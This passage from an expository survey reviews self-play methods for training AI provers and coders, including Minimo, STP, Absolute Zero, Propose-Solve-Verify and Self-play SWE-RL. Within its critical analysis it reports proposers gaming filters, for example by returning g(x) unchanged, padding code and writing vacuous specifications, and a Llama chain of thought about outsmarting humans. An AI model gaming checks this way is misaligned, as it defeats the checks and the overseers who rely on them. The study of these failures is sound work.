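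Proving theorems without lemmas limits how deep Minimo's theorems can go, because such proofs can be exponentially longer than proofs with lemmas. If each of ten theorems uses the previous one twice, the whole chain needs only 18 citations, but without citations the proof of the tenth theorem contains the proof of the first 512 times. A search with 1,000 expansions could not realistically find a proof that long. Minimo therefore finds harder provable statements mostly by making them longer and more complicated.

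Definitions shorten statements. A prime is a number $n>1$ such that every $k$ that divides $n$ is either 1 or $n$, where "$k$ divides $n$" means that $n=qk$ for some $q$. Without the words "prime" and "divides", a conjecture has to include both definitions in full each time it refers to a prime, and Minimo allows only 150 fragments for the whole statement.

*Compression is all you need* (2026) contains a simple model of this effect, in which a deduction is a string of symbols and a definition or theorem is a name for part of the string. Given names for blocks of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 copies of the letter $a$, one can write a thousand $a$'s with six names. A very sparse set of names exponentially expands what one can express when the order of symbols doesn't matter, but even a much denser set gives only linear growth when it does. The paper argues that human mathematics is a tiny part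 of all valid deductions and differs from the rest in how well nested definitions and lemmas compress it. Minimo's proposer chooses from the valid statements without favoring those that compress well.

Real libraries avoid a lot of repetition by using lemmas. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) removed the lemmas from Lean proofs and searched the results for repeated pieces. Mathlib, Lean's main library, achieves 73% of the compression that its proofs allow, and human research code achieves 61%. AI-written proofs had two to four times as much compression available as Mathlib's. These figures cover only exact repetition, so they leave out the arguably more important general lemmas that mathematicians apply to many different cases.

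### Deciding what to keep

One fix is to let the system add theorems to its library, but it can't add all of them. Each added theorem is another possible step at every point in the search, and Poesia and colleagues warn that with a large library, Peano would take prohibitively long to list the possible steps. A system therefore has to choose theorems that will be useful later.

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined two systems that build libraries of their own tools for later use. LEGO-Prover stores lemmas, and TroVE stores Python functions. Papers on both had reported higher accuracy, but the systems almost never reused anything they had stored. Further experiments suggested that the gains came mainly from correcting errors and comparing several answers.

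Kasriel, Lu and colleagues (2025) added a test of usefulness to Minimo's loop in *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics*. Their method, UseFor, scores a theorem highly if later proofs reuse it and if having it available makes those proofs more probable. In the example above, a lemma that replaced five of the nine steps with one would raise the probability of the proof from 0.13 to 0.33. The group-theory conjecture would probably score badly, because hardly any proof would need it. Kasriel and colleagues report that the trained model produced many useful theorems in all three of Minimo's subjects. They measured usefulness by how often the system reused its lemmas and by a language model's ratings, neither of which shows that the theorems help anyone else prove anything.

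Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, tested this directly. Their agent starts with three axioms of propositional logic,

$$A\to(B\to A),$$
$$(A\to(B\to C))\to((A\to B)\to(A\to C)),$$
$$(\neg A\to\neg B)\to(B\to A),$$

and one rule, modus ponens, which derives $Y$ from $X$ and $X\to Y$. In each attempt the agent takes at most seven actions, each of which either brings in an axiom or applies the rule. Whenever this leaves a single formula, the agent has proved a theorem. It trains on the proof and adds the theorem to its list of goals, even if it was aiming for something else, so this is a form of hindsight relabelling.

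After each generation of training, the algorithm picks theorems for the library. It discards any theorem that is a special case of another, then ranks the rest by how rarely the agent proves them again. The top ones become new actions the agent can use like axioms. Over six generations, the algorithm added 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 theorems, for a total of 38. Because the limit of seven actions never changed, the agent could only reach theorems that need longer proofs from the axioms by using a larger library.

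Two of the library's theorems show how this works:

$$\text{Thm1: } \neg A\to(A\to B)$$
$$\text{Thm2: } P\to(D\to Q)$$

Thm1 says that a contradiction implies anything, which is a standard fact. In Thm2, $P$ and $Q$ stand for the parts of the second axiom before and after its main arrow. The axiom is thus $P\to Q$, and Thm2 only inserts an unnecessary assumption $D$, which looks like the padding that Minimo produced in arithmetic. But the two theorems together give a short proof of $A\to(\neg A\to B)$. Applying Thm2 to Thm1 gives

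$$D\to((\neg A\to A)\to(\neg A\to B)).$$

The second axiom turns this into $(D\to(\neg A\to A))\to(D\to(\neg A\to B))$. Setting the extra assumption $D$ to $A$ makes the part before the main arrow an instance of the first axiom, so modus ponens finishes the proof.

The proof takes seven actions. Thm1 and Thm2 can each be proved in seven actions too, and writing out those proofs in place of the names brings the total to 19. OpenAI's GPT-5 failed to prove this statement from the axioms alone, even at its highest reasoning setting, but succeeded with the library, using these two theorems.

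The agent discovered tens of thousands of theorems, which covered nine of the 30 problems (30%) from Kleene's book. GPT-5 at its highest setting solved about 23% without this library of theorems, and the library improved the results of every version of GPT-5 that Ota and colleagues tried. The test is small, with only 30 problems, and each version of GPT-5 had one try at each. The results also can't be compared with Minimo's, because Minimo had more convenient rules of logic. Still, the test shows that theorems from a system with no human examples can help a different solver.

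The ranking still favours theorems that are hard to prove again, much as Minimo favours improbable proofs. Removing special cases takes out some of the padding. For example, the version with $x$ would replace the group-theory conjecture if the agent had found that too, but the extra copies of $e$ would remain. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (2026) proposes a more direct criterion, under which a statement is a valuable lemma if its proof greatly compresses a large collection of other proofs. The method generates the collection, finds recurring pieces, ranks them by expected usefulness and adds the top ones as extra axioms.

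How a system organises its library also matters. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns lemmas from human-written training problems. The system alternates between proving theorems and tidying its library, which it keeps below 100 lemmas by merging similar ones and dropping those it rarely uses. It proved 104 of 154 inequality problems with this library and 55 without one. When Zhang and colleagues removed both the repeated tidying and the grouping of similar lemmas, the library became much larger and the system proved only 53. On average, proofs of new problems used 58% of the lemmas in the full system's libraries. Reuse is therefore possible, but here people had chosen the problems that the lemmas came from.

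### Adding definitions

A growing library of theorems shortens proofs but not statements. To shorten statements, a system has to invent definitions. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha et al., 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment with nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures. One rule adds "there exists" to a concept. It turns "$x$ times $z$ equals $y$" into "there is a $z$ such that $x$ times $z$ equals $y$", which means "$x$ divides $y$". Later definitions and conjectures can use this new concept, and an automatic prover checks the conjectures.

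Most of the enormous number of possible definitions are worthless. *Compression is all you need* leaves open whether an agent could find good ones efficiently enough to guide its exploration. FERMAT narrows the search with a program that scores how interesting each concept is. Tsoukalas and colleagues choose this program by rewarding it for leading the system to concepts on a list of well-known ones. With the resulting programs, the system found more of these concepts than it did with earlier hand-written scores, both in elementary number theory and in finite fields (finite number systems with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division). But the list comes from human mathematics, and Minimo was designed to work without human mathematics.

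## Conjectures derived from known theorems

The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), by Dong and Ma, starts from human mathematics and is designed to stay close to it. A pretrained model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer derives each conjecture from a seed theorem, which is a statement from an existing collection that the solver has already proved. Minimo started only from axioms, so it had no seed theorems to keep its conjectures close to human mathematics.

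In 2020, Wang and Deng's *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems* presented MetaGen, an earlier system that generates theorems to train a prover. MetaGen combines pieces of existing proofs into new theorems and learns to make them resemble human-written ones, regardless of difficulty. Adding ten million of these theorems to a prover's training data increased the number of test theorems it proved from 557 to 600, out of 2,720. MetaGen's theorems come with proofs, whereas STP's proposer writes only a statement, which may be false.

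### From a seed to a variant

The proposer's prompt contains a seed theorem, a proof of it that the solver found earlier, and a lemma which that proof uses. In one example the lemma is $a^2\ge 0$ and the seed is

$$a^2+b^2+c^2\le \tfrac14+a^3+b^3+c^3$$

for nonnegative numbers $a,b,c$ that add up to 1. The proposer's answer concerns positive numbers with the same sum:

$$\frac{a^3}{ab}+\frac{b^3}{bc}+\frac{c^3}{ca}\ge 1-a^2-b^2-c^2.$$

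To teach the model this task, Dong and Ma searched libraries of human-written proofs for pairs of theorems in the same file whose proofs use the same lemma. The model learned to write the later theorem when given the earlier one. Since a library file usually covers one topic, like a textbook chapter, the later theorem is often a sensible thing to prove next.

Some lemmas, such as $a^2\ge 0$, occur in so many proofs that they would dominate the prompts, so Dong and Ma limit each lemma to a tenth of the prompts. For about half of the proofs, they also add a prompt with an empty placeholder lemma, which lets the proposer go in any direction.

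STP takes seeds only from the original collection, so every conjecture is one step away from a statement that came from outside the loop. It gets new seeds only when the solver proves another statement from the collection. In Chen and Li's theory, the proposer can instead move from one conjecture to the next, which is how the number of provable theorems grows exponentially in their model.

### What the proposer trains on

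The solver attempts each conjecture 32 times. A conjecture can enter the proposer's training data only if between one and eight attempts succeed, which is a pass rate above zero and no higher than 1/4. This removes conjectures that are trivial, false, or still out of the solver's reach.

STP also requires an accepted proof to use the lemma from the prompt. This relevance test is meant to filter out idiosyncratic conjectures, which can be true and suitably hard but unrelated to their seed. The test is loose, because the lemma $a^2\ge 0$ helps prove many inequalities and the placeholder lemma excludes nothing. It also doesn't stop the proposer from copying the seed, since a copy with renamed variables would have the same proof. To prevent copying in the Isabelle experiments, Dong and Ma rejected any conjecture that Isabelle could directly recognise as equivalent to its seed.

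Next comes what Dong and Ma call an elegancy filter. It gives each remaining conjecture $c$ the score

$$E(c)=\frac{\text{length of the shortest accepted proof of } c}{\text{length of } c}$$

and discards the lowest-scoring fifth. This targets degenerate problems, specifically those that are hard only because their statements are long and complicated. A 300-character statement with a 60-character proof scores 0.2, while a 60-character statement with a 120-character proof scores 2.

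The filter has two weaknesses. It always removes a fifth of the conjectures in a round, so if half of them are padded, more than a third of those left will be padded even if the filter makes no mistakes. It also depends on padding taking few steps to remove in a proof. Lean has commands that simplify a whole expression at once, so padding may add nothing to the proof. In Minimo, each unnecessary symbol took further steps to remove, so padding also lengthened the proof, and a ratio like this one would have changed much less.

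The last condition concerns the conjectures as a group. In early experiments, Dong and Ma found that after several rounds most conjectures were about algebraic manipulation, even when some seeds came from number theory. Each conjecture might have been fine by itself. To counter this narrowing, they weight the surviving conjectures so that the set resembles the statements the solver has not yet proved.

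They measure the resemblance by the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into another by moving weight around. Let $P(x)$ be the weight of conjecture $x$, let $Q(y)$ be the weight of unproved statement $y$, and let $d(x,y)$ be the cost of moving one unit of weight from $x$ to $y$. Then

$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\mu\ge 0}\sum_{x,y}\mu(x,y)\,d(x,y),$$

where $\mu(x,y)$ is the amount moved from $x$ to $y$. The amounts leaving each $x$ must add up to $P(x)$, and those arriving at each $y$ must add up to $Q(y)$. The cost is low when the model represents the two statements by similar lists of numbers. Dong and Ma expect this to happen when their proofs use similar techniques.

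$Q$ is fixed, with equal weight on every unproved statement, and the algorithm chooses $P$ to minimize the distance. It does this by assigning all of each unproved statement's weight to the nearest conjecture. Suppose 80 inequalities and 20 number theory conjectures survive, and the unproved statements are split evenly between the two topics. If the nearest conjecture is always on the same topic as the statement, the number theory conjectures get an average weight of 2.5 and the inequalities about 0.6. In practice, a conjecture receives no more weight once its total passes 3, because very large weights could make training unstable.

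Dong and Ma found in a sample of 20 that many of the unproved statements are faulty, and these statements also influence the weights. This is probably not a serious problem, since any conjecture that receives the weight has an accepted proof. But it could bias training towards topics that the translation software handles badly, and the bias could grow as the solver proves the sound statements and the faulty ones remain.

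Dong and Ma report no run with any of these conditions switched off, so it is unclear how much each one helps.

### The Lean and Isabelle runs

For the main run in Lean, Dong and Ma started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that DeepSeek had trained to write Lean proofs. Over 48 rounds, STP generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5% (about 25,400) of the 89,221 statements left in LeanWorkbook after Dong and Ma removed duplicates. Software had translated these statements into Lean, mostly from problems on an online forum.

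Dong and Ma describe this as double the previous best result, about 13%, which Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) achieved by expert iteration. But Wu and colleagues used a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-play. Soon afterwards, *Goedel-Prover* (2025), which also used expert iteration, reported proofs of 29,700 of the full collection's 140,000 statements, or 21%. This percentage isn't directly comparable with STP's because of the duplicates, but it suggests that self-play's advantage over good expert iteration was much less than twofold.

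Dong and Ma's own comparisons are more informative. They gave expert iteration 64 attempts per statement to match STP's 32 attempts at each statement plus 32 at each conjecture. STP proved more of LeanWorkbook than expert iteration did with the same starting model and number of attempts. In Isabelle, they ran STP for 58 rounds, then returned to two intermediate versions of the model and continued from each with either expert iteration or sampling without further training. STP did better than both alternatives from both starting points.

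They attribute the advantage to a denser training signal. In the Isabelle run, the solver proved at least 47% of the conjectures, while 2.5 million attempts at unproved statements produced 131 correct proofs, enough to cover at most 0.17% of those statements.

A high success rate doesn't show that the conjectures helped train the solver, since a proposer that wrote only $2+2=4$ would achieve 100%. Better evidence comes from the end of the Lean run, when Dong and Ma retrained the original model on correct proofs from the whole run, once with the proofs of conjectures and once without. They tested both versions with 128 attempts per problem. Including the conjectures raised the score from 58.3% to 61.2% on miniF2F (high-school competition problems) and from 17.4% to 19.5% on ProofNet (university-level problems).

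This probably understates the value of the conjectures, because the version without them still trained on proofs of LeanWorkbook statements, some of which the solver had found only after practising on conjectures.

### What the conjectures look like

Dong and Ma print three conjectures from the last round, which they selected by hand. The best of them starts from the seed

$$\sum_{k\ge 0}\left(\tfrac14\right)^k\frac{\sqrt5}{4}=\frac{\sqrt5}{3}$$

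and replaces $\sqrt5/4$ with a variable:

$$\sum_{i\ge 0}\left(\tfrac14\right)^i a=\frac{a}{1-\frac14}\quad\text{for } 0<a\le 1.$$

A mathematician might well do the same, because the argument doesn't depend on the seed's particular number. The condition on $a$ is also unnecessary, since the formula holds for every real number. The other two are the power inequality $(1+x)^{2n}\ge 1+x^n$, whose proof expands powers much as its seed's proof does, and the remainder bound that Dong and Ma call unusual.

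Hand-picked examples show what the proposer can do, but not what a typical conjecture looks like. Two others, which Dong and Ma include only to illustrate the input and output format, are less flattering. One is the inequality with $a^3/(ab)$ above. Its left side is always at least 1 and its right side at most 2/3, so it holds with plenty of room. The other asks for a proof that, if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive and add up to 1, then

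$$\frac{a}{a^2}+\frac{b}{b^2}+\frac{c}{c^2}\ge\frac34$$

and

$$\frac{1}{(a+b+c)^2}+\frac{1}{(b+c+a)^2}+\frac{1}{(c+a+b)^2}\ge\frac34.$$

Every denominator in the second inequality is 1, so its left side is 3. The left side of the first simplifies to $1/a+1/b+1/c$, which is at least 9. The elegancy filter is meant to catch artificially complicated goals like this, though Dong and Ma don't say whether it did.

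Four of these five conjectures are weaker than they could be. Even the power inequality remains true with $n$ in place of $2n$. Five examples are too few to establish a pattern, but there is a plausible reason to expect one. The proposer can't check whether a conjecture is true, and a loose inequality is more likely to be true than a sharp one. False conjectures never enter the proposer's training data, but loose ones can if they are still hard enough for the solver.

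### Scores from early 2025

When Dong and Ma released STP, it had the best results among systems that write a whole proof in a single pass. With 3,200 attempts per problem, it solved 65.0% of miniF2F's test problems, 23.9% of ProofNet's, and 8 of the 644 problems then in PutnamBench, which is drawn from a difficult undergraduate competition.

The miniF2F score is partly due to practice on similar problems, because the main run also trained on miniF2F's validation problems, a separate set of the same kind. In the second half of the run, each unproved validation statement gave weight to 128 conjectures, while a LeanWorkbook statement gave weight to one. A shorter run of 24 rounds that used only LeanWorkbook reached 61.1%.

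Other systems soon overtook these scores. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at 88.9% on miniF2F in April 2025. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reported the first system to solve all 244 test problems, two of them with the help of proofs in ordinary language. On PutnamBench, which had grown to 672 problems, the January 2026 leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) listed STP with 8 problems solved and the leading system with 668. That system, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), had solved all 672 by August 2026, at an average cost of about \$74 per problem. It also corrected errors in 28 of the formal statements, and its developers checked each correction by hand.

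The newest systems use far more computation on each problem and check partial results with Lean while working, so their lead is little evidence for or against self-play. But small models that write whole proofs also outperform STP, which has 7 billion parameters, by a wide margin. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) lists the 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 at 90.2% on miniF2F with 8,192 attempts.

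Many newer systems still invent their own statements, but do so while working on a particular theorem. Aleph proved an average of 18 lemmas and theorems per PutnamBench problem, and Goedel-Architect plans a network of lemmas leading to the theorem it has to prove. These lemmas face a stricter test of relevance than STP's conjectures, because a lemma is useful only if it helps complete the proof, while STP's conjectures have to help indirectly, by making the solver better at other problems. When Bailey and colleagues ran STP's code on their target problems, their own system overtook it after about a million attempts. They also found that rewarding a proposer for the pass rate alone goes wrong in longer runs.

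## Programming tasks checked by running them

If a model invents a program and an input for it, running the program produces the correct output, so nobody has to write the answer. Absolute Zero, the system by Zhao and colleagues, builds all its training tasks this way. One language model acts as both proposer and solver, and a Python interpreter is the checker.

Absolute Zero creates each task by starting from a solution and hiding part of it. Each task therefore has at least one solution, whereas a conjecture may be false. The task can still be too hard for the solver.

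### Three tasks from one program

Each task comes from a triplet of a program, an input and the output that the program returns for it. This program is a rewritten version of a published example:

```
def f(numbers):
    table = [2, 3, 1, 0, 4]
    return sum(table[n] for n in numbers)
```

It replaces each number with the entry at that position in the table, counting from 0, and adds the results. For the input `[1, 2, 3]` the table gives 3, 1 and 0, so the output is 4.

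In a *deduction* task, the solver gets the program and the input and has to predict the output, 4. In an *abduction* task, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output. The original `[1, 2, 3]` is correct, but so are `[4]` and `[0, 0]`, because Python runs the program on the solver's input and compares only the outputs.

In an *induction* task, the solver has to write the program itself. The proposer takes a program from an earlier task and writes ten inputs for it, along with a message to the solver. Python computes the outputs. The solver sees the message and the first five input-output pairs. Its program also has to be right on the other five, so the solver can't pass by listing the outputs it has seen.

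For the program above, the visible pairs were

$$f([0])=2,\quad f([1,2,3])=4,\quad f([4,1])=7,$$
$$f([2,1,0])=6,\quad f([3,0,2,4])=7.$$

The message describes the function only as turning a list of whole numbers into one number. The solver therefore has to guess that each number has a fixed value and that the function adds these values up. The five pairs then give five equations in five unknowns, whose only solution is the table in the program.

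### Validation and the task buffer

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input. The task is invalid if the program crashes, returns nothing, or uses a banned module. Some banned modules, such as `subprocess`, could interfere with the computer, while others, such as `random` and `datetime`, would make the output unpredictable.

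Python then runs the program a second time and compares the outputs. This test is rough, since a program that returned an unusual answer one time in ten would still pass it 82% of the time. But few such programs should reach this step, because the obvious sources of randomness are banned.

Every valid triplet goes into a buffer, even if it earned the proposer no reward. For each new deduction or abduction task, the proposer receives six triplets drawn at random from the buffer and an instruction to write something different. The buffer also supplies old tasks when the proposer produces too few valid ones to fill a batch.

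The buffer starts with a single triplet, whose program is the identity function (it returns its input unchanged). Before any training, the model writes an initial stock of programs, using this one as its first example. Zhao and colleagues say the model could have managed without this example. Training then runs for 500 steps, with the proposer's reward based on the pass rate over eight attempts.

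### Larger models, larger gains

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5 and Llama are families of openly available models, and the "Coder" versions have had extra training on code.

| Starting model | Coding score | Mathematics score | Gain in the average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 to 54.9 | 18.8 to 26.5 | 5.7 |
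| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 to 61.6 | 23.9 to 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 to 63.6 | 20.2 to 43.0 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 52.0 to 55.2 | 27.5 to 38.4 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 to 31.6 | 3.4 to 6.8 | 3.2 |

Larger models gained more on average, as Zhao and colleagues conclude, but only because of their gains in mathematics. In coding, the three Coder models gained 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 points, with no trend by size. The largest model also started with a lower mathematics score than the middle one, so part of its improvement was catching up. For Llama, training on 8,500 human-written mathematics problems worked better, with a gain of 4.5 points.

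To see what the proposer contributes, Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system, using the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they trained the model only as a solver and merely prompted it to propose tasks, the average fell from 46.8 to 45.4. The starting model scored 39.8, so about four fifths of the gain remained without any learnability reward. (The proposer still changed during training, since it shares its parameters with the solver.)

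Other changes lowered the average more. Replacing the six past triplets with a fixed prompt reduced it to 43.8, as did removing induction tasks. Training on deduction alone reduced it to 43.3. These differences are small and come from a single model, but they suggest that varied tasks helped more than training the proposer to hit the right difficulty.

### What the programs look like

During training, Zhao and colleagues recorded two measures of the proposed programs' complexity. One adds points for branches and nested loops, and the other is based on counts of operators and operands. They also recorded two measures of diversity: how many edits separate a program's structure from those of the examples in the prompt, and how rarely its answer had come up before. All four measures rose, although none was part of the reward.

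Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the proposer learning to write more challenging and varied tasks. They may be right, but padding a program also raises both complexity scores, and a longer program usually takes more edits to turn into another program. The prompt also encourages this trend, since it calls for long multi-step reasoning and creativity and describes the task as an IQ test.

When the solver wrote its own version of a program in an induction task, its version scored on average 0.27 points lower than the proposer's on the measure that counts branches and loops. This suggests at least some padding, and Zhao and colleagues think the proposer often makes its code more convoluted than necessary. But the difference is small, since one extra branch adds at least one point.

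The printed examples vary, but several are standard programming exercises, such as finding the longest stretch of a list with at most $k$ distinct values, or all pairs of numbers with a given product. These could easily come up in a job interview, but the candidate would have to write the code, whereas Absolute Zero's solver usually gets the finished code and has to work out what it does without running it. That skill is useful for reading or debugging code, though a programmer who only wanted the output would run the program.

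In another example, the program is valid but far from the proposer's plan, which was to rebuild a matrix from a jumbled list of elements. The program uses only the length of the list, from which it fills a four-by-four grid by an arbitrary formula. According to a comment near the end, the last transformation leaves everything unchanged "for demonstration". The output begins 0, 11, 10, 1, and working backwards through the formula shows that any list of 20 elements produces it, so twenty zeros would be a correct answer. Running the code in Python can't detect this kind of failure because it doesn't check the program against the plan.

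A task for the Llama version asks whether a function returns True or False for the word "cookie". The function checks in a roundabout way whether a word begins with "code", and its last test doesn't affect the result. The solver wrongly reasoned that the comparison would succeed but still gave the correct answer, False. Checking only the final answer rewards this response as much as one with sound reasoning, and with two possible answers a guess is often right.

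While proposing a task, the Llama version also produced a chain of thought describing a "ludicrous and convoluted" function meant to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and say such systems still need human oversight.

### Attempts that failed

Zhao and colleagues tried and dropped several ideas, including one to make programs build on one another, as theorems in a growing library do. For about half of the new programs, the proposer had to write code that called between one and three earlier programs, and a filter removed any new program that didn't.

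The proposer often wrote an $f$ that just returned $g(x)$. This satisfies the requirement and passes the filter, but the task is the same as the old one. Zhao and colleagues suggest, but did not try, penalising programs whose output equals that of $g$. A proposer could get around that rule by returning $g(x)+1$.

Rewarding diversity directly made no significant difference. Choosing recent programs as prompt examples, instead of drawing evenly from the whole buffer, led to signs of collapse. Filling the initial buffer with problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, made coding scores rise faster at first, but they levelled off at about the same height, and mathematics scores were lower than in the ordinary version.

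Two attempts to clean up the tasks lowered performance. Removing comments from the programs made the tasks harder, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that some tasks were impossible without the hints in the comments. Some programs also contained global variables (values defined outside the function) that gave away the answer. Removing these also lowered performance, so Zhao and colleagues kept them. They argue that the solver may still learn by reasoning its way to an answer it can see. But a pass rate doesn't distinguish a solver that worked out the answer from one that read it in the code.

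### Specifications that cover every input

Absolute Zero checks an answer on one input, or on ten for induction tasks. Programmers usually need code that works for every input, and a few tests can't show that it does. For example, a function meant to detect primes that returns True only for 3 will pass if 3 is the only input tested.

Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, therefore used proofs instead of tests. Their proposer writes a formal specification, which states what inputs a function may receive (the precondition) and what must be true of its output (the postcondition). The solver writes a Rust program with annotations to help prove it correct. The checker, Verus, then tries to prove that the program meets the specification for every permitted input.

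For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the precondition is that the list isn't empty. The postcondition is that the output is in the list and no element is larger than it. The solver also has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that stays true after each pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that the current maximum satisfies the postcondition for the elements examined so far.

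Wilf and colleagues control difficulty by prompting the proposer, without training it or using a learnability reward. The solver attempts each specification ten times, and the pass rate determines its label: easy at 80% or above, medium from 20% up to 80%, hard below 20%, and impossible if every attempt fails. The proposer's prompt contains three example specifications for each label and asks for a new one with a given label. Each label, including "impossible", is requested a quarter of the time.

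The solver trains by expert iteration on programs that Verus accepted, with at most one per specification. Verus sometimes fails to find a proof for a correct program, so Wilf and colleagues avoid methods that penalise rejected programs.

Training began with a 3-billion-parameter model and 274 specifications translated from Dafny, another verification language. On MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, the trained solver's first attempt succeeded 25.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for expert iteration without new specifications. On a second set, HumanEval, the figures were 16.2% and 11.0%. Increasing the number of new specifications per round from 4,000 to 32,000 raised the MBPP score from 21.8% to 32.0% but left the HumanEval score at about 14%. Extra specifications seem to improve results only on test sets to which the original specifications were already relevant.

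Writing the specifications in stages also helped. In a run that started from the Dafny set and was tested on it, the score was 21.0% when the proposer wrote 1,000 new specifications all at once and 42.3% when it wrote the same number over five rounds, with fresh labels and a better solver each round.

Training on every program, whether or not Verus had accepted it, roughly halved first-attempt scores. Removing the difficulty labels from the prompt lowered the average score by 5.6%, while using the same example specifications throughout lowered it by 10.6%. In Absolute Zero, too, varying the examples mattered about twice as much as steering the difficulty.

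One reason may be that the steering was weak. Specifications meant to be easy had an average pass rate of 55%, compared with 36% for those meant to be hard, and pass rates varied very widely within both groups. Asking only for hard problems did slightly worse than asking for all four kinds.

### Valid but vacuous

Verus verifies that a program meets its specification, but the specification may require little or nothing. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and the proposer changes the precondition to require a list of negative length. No such list exists, so a program has no permitted input on which to fail, and every program Verus can process meets the specification. The same happens if the specification requires only that the output equal itself.

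A less obvious case is a specification that omits the requirement that the output be in the list. A program can then ignore the list and return 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, and Verus will correctly prove that no element is larger.

Wilf and colleagues filter specifications before giving them to the solver. They attach each one to a dummy program that Verus accepts without verifying, and keep the specification if Verus reports no errors. Slightly less than half of the distinct specifications passed. Verus never checks whether any program could meet the specification, so passing can't establish that it is logically consistent, although Wilf and colleagues say it does. All three faulty specifications above would pass, as would one that requires a number to be both above and below zero.

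The impossible specification does little harm, because it yields no programs to train on. The vacuous ones do more, because Wilf and colleagues keep problems that the solver always solves, label them easy and train on the solutions. Absolute Zero would give no reward for such problems. A vacuous specification might even appear in later prompts as an example of an easy problem. Wilf and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

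Language models often write weak specifications. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated model-generated specifications for Rust programs, together with the proofs, across 762 programming tasks. Of the results that Verus accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks without a warning. The checks looked for vacuous specifications, tested sample inputs and outputs, and compared each specification with a reference. A warning doesn't always mean a fault, since the comparison relies on proofs that can fail for other reasons, but the sample tests alone rejected 23.6% of the accepted results.

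One specification was for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection. It required the output to be as short as the shortest list but did not require it to be in the collection, so a program given `[1, 2]` and `[3]` could return `[9]`.

The vacuity check needs no reference, so it could serve as an admission filter in self-play. Verus tries to prove that the precondition is always false or that the postcondition is always true, and if either proof succeeds, the specification can be rejected. This would catch the negative length and the output that equals itself. Checking only how a specification is written would not be enough. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes a check for whether a postcondition refers to a named specification, and points out that it passes an always-true statement with a name but can fail a meaningful one without a name.

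The missing requirement is harder to catch. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that wrongly allowed results below −1. The verifier accepted the program, and only test cases revealed the mistake. But test cases depend on somebody knowing what the function should do. In self-play, nobody asked for the largest number in a list, so a specification without the second requirement is a valid specification of a different problem, and the solver learns very little from solving it.

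### Bugs in real software

A self-play system can also start from software that people use. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that a person who could only interact with a Python interpreter, as the model does in Absolute Zero, would learn all the intricacies of Python but not the much greater knowledge in real codebases. In the paper's system, one model introduces bugs into existing software projects and then tries to repair them.

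The proposer explores a project, works out how to run its tests, and writes a change that introduces a bug. It also removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. The solver receives the broken project and the original versions of those tests, which specify what the repaired code must do.

Before the solver sees a bug, a program checks that some tests that used to pass now fail. It then restores each changed file on its own and checks that this makes at least one failing test pass. This second check prevents the proposer from altering many files when only one matters. Because it restores whole files, it can miss pointless changes within a file.

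Even with these checks, a proposer given a simple prompt ended up making superficial one-line bugs, from which the solver learned little. Wei and colleagues got better results by telling the proposer to delete substantial pieces of code or undo changes from the project's history. They also reused the solver's failed repairs as new bugs, since these resemble the mistakes developers make.

The trained model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks that test repairs to real projects. Throughout training, it outscored a version trained on human-written bug reports, even though the benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language and it received only tests during self-play. *SWE-growth* (2026) brings the problems even closer to real ones by training its proposer on issues developers had already resolved and tasks the solver had recently failed.

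### Rewarding structure

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses commercial optimisation software such as Gurobi as the checker. This software finds the best solution to a set of equations and inequalities. The proposer writes a practical problem in words, such as planning a factory's production, along with a mathematical version and code to solve it. The solver is given only the words and has to reconstruct the mathematical version and the code. Its answer counts as correct if it reaches the same optimal value as the proposer's code.

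To earn the proposer a reward, a problem must have an optimal solution that Gurobi can find. The reward is higher if the problem uses many variables, has constraints that aren't trivial or duplicated, and connects these constraints through shared variables. It doesn't depend directly on the pass rate. Suppose a bakery makes fifty products, each with its own limit. The problem is long but easy, because the bakery can decide on each product separately. If the products share the same limited flour and oven time, each decision affects the others. A reward for shared variables is higher for the second problem, whereas a count of variables would be the same for both.

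Jiang and colleagues still use the pass rate indirectly. After each round, they look at the structure of the problems that were moderately difficult for the solver and adjust the reward to favour that structure. In their comparison, this worked better than a reward based on the pass rate itself.

Such a reward is possible because optimisation problems have well-understood signs of complexity that a program can measure. But Gurobi only checks the mathematics, not whether the story matches it. If the equations limit the bakery to 100 loaves a day and the limit in the story is 120, a solver that reads the story correctly will get a different optimal value, and the system will mark it wrong.

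## Problems without a reliable answer key

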